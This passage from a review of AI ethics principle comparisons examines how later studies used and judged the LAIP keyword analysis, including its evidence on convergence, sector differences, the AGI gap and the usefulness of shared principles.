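In 2025 China overtook the United States to take first place, and the United States dropped to second. The team attributes the American fall mainly to the repeal of Executive Order 14110, a presidential order on AI safety, and says the country scored lower because it was still drafting new legislation. But the appendix uses the United States as an example of a country that gets full marks for comprehensive AI laws, because it has some in force and more in preparation. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the edition was a pre-release version, so one of them may have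 been out of date.

Chinese public funds paid for the index, which ranked China first, and this raises the question of bias. A year later, *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), on another Chinese index from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, put the United States first and China second. The difference suggests that Chinese researchers do not automatically rank their own country first. It does not show that either ranking is biased, because the two cover different years and probably use different indicators.

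The AGILE Index's indicators for the effectiveness of governance cover public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusion, the openness of models and data, and the amount of research on governance. None of them shows whether companies or officials follow the principles they have published, so the index does not measure the gap that MERICS describes.

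## How other researchers have used and judged the comparison

Other writers have used LAIP to find documents, cited it as an earlier study, and treated it as evidence about whether AI principles agree. Using it as evidence requires knowing what its 2018 word counts can show, but using it to find documents doesn't depend on those counts.

### Finding documents and citing the study

TechNode's 2019 article on the Beijing AI Principles referred readers to LAIP for a full list of principles. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) relied on it much more heavily in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a review of 200 documents. They started with 90 documents from LAIP and 167 from the NGO AlgorithmWatch's inventory, removed the duplicates, and then searched the web for more. Since the two collections total 257 entries, at least 57 must have been duplicates or otherwise unsuitable.

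The team read the documents instead of using LAIP's keyword lists, so flaws in those lists could not affect the results. LAIP's choice of documents could still have affected the results, though the second inventory and the web search reduce that risk. The final sample includes 11 Chinese documents and 58 American ones. LAIP probably supplied some of the Chinese texts, which the team read in translation because it did not work in Chinese.

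Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite LAIP as an earlier assessment of the field but did not include it among the four collections of links where they began their search. They say they had to design a search procedure because no unified database of AI ethics guidelines existed, which was a fair claim since LAIP was only a few months old.

Searching LAIP would have added little to Jobin and colleagues' list, which includes 21 of the 24 publishers and initiatives in LAIP's 2018 corpus. The missing three are Stanford's initiative, Etzioni's rules and Zeng's Harmonious AI Principles.

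Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, list LAIP in a table with 11 other studies of AI principles and related work. LAIP's method is the only one they describe as quantitative, and they note that its team chose the ten themes by hand. They also mention that LAIP comments on differences between the public and private sectors, and say that most research had focused on finding consensus.

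### Comparison with hand-coded reviews

Four reviews that covered more documents than LAIP's 27 relied on people to read and label the texts. One is Harvard's *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues. Another is the 2021 study by Schiff and colleagues, in which two people coded every document separately and then spent more than 40 hours in total resolving their disagreements.

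| Review | Documents | Topics | Languages | Most common topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | English, French, German, Greek, Italian | Transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish | Fairness (100%), privacy (97%), accountability (97%) |
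| Schiff and colleagues (2021) | 112 | 25 | English, including translations | Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | English, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish, including translations | Transparency first; reliability, safety and security in 78% |

The reviews are not fully independent of LAIP or of each other. Jobin and colleagues cover most of LAIP's original publishers, Schiff and colleagues checked their collection against Jobin's, and Corrêa and colleagues used LAIP as one of their starting points. Agreement between the studies therefore supports the claim that counting words and having people read the documents give similar results more strongly than the claim that AI principles agree across the world.

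Jobin and colleagues' findings support LAIP's choice of topics fairly well. The researchers first tagged relevant passages, then grouped the tags into principles. Five principles each appear in more than half of their documents: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. All five have close equivalents among LAIP's ten topics.

The match is worse for humanity and collaboration. Humanity is a leading topic in all three of LAIP's groups of publishers, but Jobin and colleagues found dignity in only 13 of 84 documents. Much of this difference is probably due to definitions, since LAIP's humanity topic also covers general terms such as "human-centered". Collaboration isn't one of Jobin's 11 principles, and the team treats cooperation mainly as a way to achieve other aims, such as preventing harm.

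#### Support for the AGI gap

The 2021 study by Schiff and colleagues gives good support to LAIP's finding that most documents omit AGI/ASI. Corrêa and colleagues found that only about 2% of their documents were concerned solely with the long term. That is apparently three documents, two from academic institutions and one from a non-profit.

Another 52% of Corrêa's documents dealt with both the short and the long term. This category includes job losses, environmental sustainability and the need to update education, so a document could qualify without mentioning AGI. The 52% therefore can't be used to confirm or refute LAIP's count.

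The claim that companies mention AGI more than other publishers is weaker. None of Corrêa's three long-term documents seems to come from a company. Jobin and colleagues also classify OpenAI as a non-profit and the Partnership on AI and ITI as private-sector alliances, which is the opposite of how LAIP classifies each of them.

#### Differences in emphasis

LAIP found that governments mention accountability less than other publishers do, and that companies mention privacy less. Fjeld and colleagues' figures suggest that few government or company documents omit these topics. Each topic appears in 97% of their 36 documents, or 35. Corrêa and colleagues attribute 13 of the 36 to governments and eight to companies, so at least 12 of the government documents must cover accountability and at least seven of the company documents must cover privacy.

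LAIP counted how often each group used the relevant words, so it could still have found real differences in emphasis. But the result doesn't mean that companies ignore privacy, since the 2021 study by Schiff and colleagues found privacy to be a consensus topic in the public, private and NGO sectors.

LAIP's finding that companies say less about security is harder to check, because the reviews by Jobin, Fjeld and Corrêa and their colleagues all merge security with safety. In Corrêa's review, companies mention this merged category most, at 87.5%, but that figure could combine a strong emphasis on safety with a weak one on security.

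Schiff and colleagues provide better evidence than LAIP that individual documents are incomplete. The documents they studied covered an average of 15.2 of 25 topics. Those from public bodies averaged 16.6, those from NGOs 15.5 and those from companies 12.

They also scored how fully each document discussed a topic. Companies had lower scores overall, mainly because they left out more topics. On the topics they raised, their scores were close to those of the other sectors. However, the coders made allowances for short documents, so a single clear sentence could count as a substantive discussion. The similar scores therefore do not mean that companies gave equally detailed guidance.

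### Younas's case for deep convergence

Jobin and colleagues describe a global convergence around their five main principles, but with significant reservations. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The corpus had no documents from China or from individual African or South American countries. Chinese-language texts were not eligible, and the search ended on 23 April 2019, about a month before the Beijing AI Principles came out. The study therefore cannot show whether Chinese documents converge with the others.

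LAIP's later collection is better suited to that question. Younas argues that the collection "reveals deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". He identifies ten shared dimensions: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability, human well-being, sustainability, collaboration, long-term responsibility and human dignity.

Younas describes his method as an "interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword taxonomy, the list of topics and related words that its compilers search for. He made no new count of the documents. Six of his ten dimensions have the same names as topics from the 2018 paper. A list of search topics is weak evidence of agreement, because it stays the same whether ten documents mention a topic or a hundred.

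AGI/ASI was on LAIP's list in 2018 even though most documents in the corpus didn't mention it. Younas's "long-term responsibility" is probably related to that topic, which makes it a doubtful example of convergence, though he may mean something broader. Sustainability and dignity are also doubtful examples, since Jobin and colleagues found them in only 14 and 13 of their 84 documents. Later documents may mention them more often, but showing this would require a count.

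On topics such as fairness and transparency, the hand-coded reviews support part of Younas's case. He argues that people from different traditions see the same questions as worth addressing together, even if they understand them differently. Fairness, for example, might come from ideas of equity in Western ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought or divine justice in Islamic law. Younas's claim is more modest than "deep ethical convergence" suggests, because it requires only agreement about which questions to address.

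Younas also argues that cultures are creating these shared values through dialogue. As evidence, he says that many documents now cite or echo each other. But documents could also be similar because their writers copied an influential text or responded separately to the same technology. Telling these explanations apart would require tracing which documents used earlier ones and how they changed them. LAIP's search for similar paragraphs could help, although similarity alone would not show who influenced whom.

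### One word with different meanings

Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of transparency. Tencent's ARCC framework calls for "algorithmic transparency and algorithmic audit" and says individuals have a right to know about AI systems. A guide from the accounting and consulting firm PwC says people must be able to "look under the hood" of AI models, and that explanations should suit different audiences, including regulators and consumers.

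The definitions sound similar, but only Tencent's mentions a right or includes auditing, which might mean a review by an outside party. Only PwC's requires explanations tailored to the audience. An engineer's report might satisfy an auditor but be unclear to a customer, so a company could meet one definition and fail the other. A word search would still count both documents as covering transparency.

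AI principles also differ on who is accountable. Most documents in Corrêa's review hold developers responsible for their systems, but some extend responsibility to users or to the algorithms. The review's example of holding algorithms responsible comes from Sage, a software company whose principles were also in LAIP's original corpus. Jobin and colleagues found a similar disagreement over whether AI itself should be accountable or only humans can be.

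Shared principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that some documents call for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while others call for people to have more control over their personal data. A developer who collects more data to improve fairness may find it harder to respect privacy. Two documents could include both values and still differ on what the developer should do.

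These examples show that readers have to compare definitions before concluding that documents agree on a policy. Documents that define transparency differently may still agree that companies should not keep the use of AI secret.

### Dotan's case against a universal core

Dotan uses LAIP in an argument against adopting one core set of principles everywhere. She compares it with four other overviews and notes that their lists of themes differ. Looking for themes common to all five would again require deciding which overviews to include and how to compare them. She concludes that researchers are unlikely to find a unique core.

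This seems right if the core has to be an exact list. But some version of fairness, transparency and avoiding harm appears in all five overviews, so a small common area may exist even if its boundaries are unclear. LAIP adds little evidence for one, because Zeng's team chose the topics before counting.

Dotan also argues that a universal core could strengthen existing inequalities of power. Most of the documents come from North America and Europe, and men wrote most of those with known authors. People affected by AI systems may have had little influence on the documents. She cites the differences between publishers in LAIP as well, though these are weak evidence of institutions' motives.

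A 2021 study by Schiff and colleagues offers better evidence on who took part. About three-quarters of the company documents it examined came from closed processes, while about half of the public-sector documents came from highly participatory ones. Participation does not guarantee influence, however, and the coders relied on each document's account of how it was written.

Dotan's objection applies only partly to LAIP's recommendation. She groups LAIP with projects that look for a common core, whereas Zeng and his co-authors wanted to combine the documents and keep what only some of them include. Their approach would preserve more minority views, but it would still leave out people who had no part in writing any of the documents, which is the main problem Dotan raises.

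### Are shared principles useful?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that agreement on principles can hide serious disagreement. Different groups looking for common values tend to settle on broad terms such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people can reasonably interpret in conflicting ways depending on their moral and political beliefs. The conflict may become clear only when someone has to turn a principle into a specific requirement.

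Suppose two banks both promise fair lending decisions. One takes this to mean applying the same credit rules to every applicant, while the other adjusts its rules so that approval rates are similar across ethnic groups. Both could sign the same principle, but their agreement would not settle which system to build. In Mittelstadt's view, each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification, which wide support for the principle does not provide.

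Mittelstadt thinks that broad principles can be useful in some settings. Medicine has them too, but it also has a common aim of promoting patients' health, a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional sanctions. AI development mostly lacks these supports. He cites a study that found that the ACM's Code of Ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Research on other professions suggests that codes affect behaviour when organisations make them part of their culture and enforce them.

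Corrêa and colleagues present a reply from Elizabeth Seger, who defends principles as a useful starting point for discussions about regulation. On this view, the vagueness of principles matters less because lawmakers can work out the details later. Principles can also help a country bring its own cultural context into new rules. A comparison such as LAIP could help legislators find topics they have overlooked, even if they cannot use it to define those topics.

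The evidence for this reply is still limited. Corrêa and colleagues cite figures from the AI Index, an annual report on the field, showing that the number of AI-related bills passed into law each year rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. Many organisations published principles in those years, so the timing is consistent with the reply. But the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political use of personal data and a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving car also happened in that period, and events like these could have prompted both the principles and the laws.

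Mittelstadt and Seger may disagree less than their positions suggest. Mittelstadt writes that a principled approach could count as successful if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. Whether it does is partly a factual question. Corrêa and colleagues report that Fjeld's team recommended tracking how AI principles relate to later decisions by courts, parliaments and government agencies. This would test the principles' usefulness more directly than another count of the words they share.
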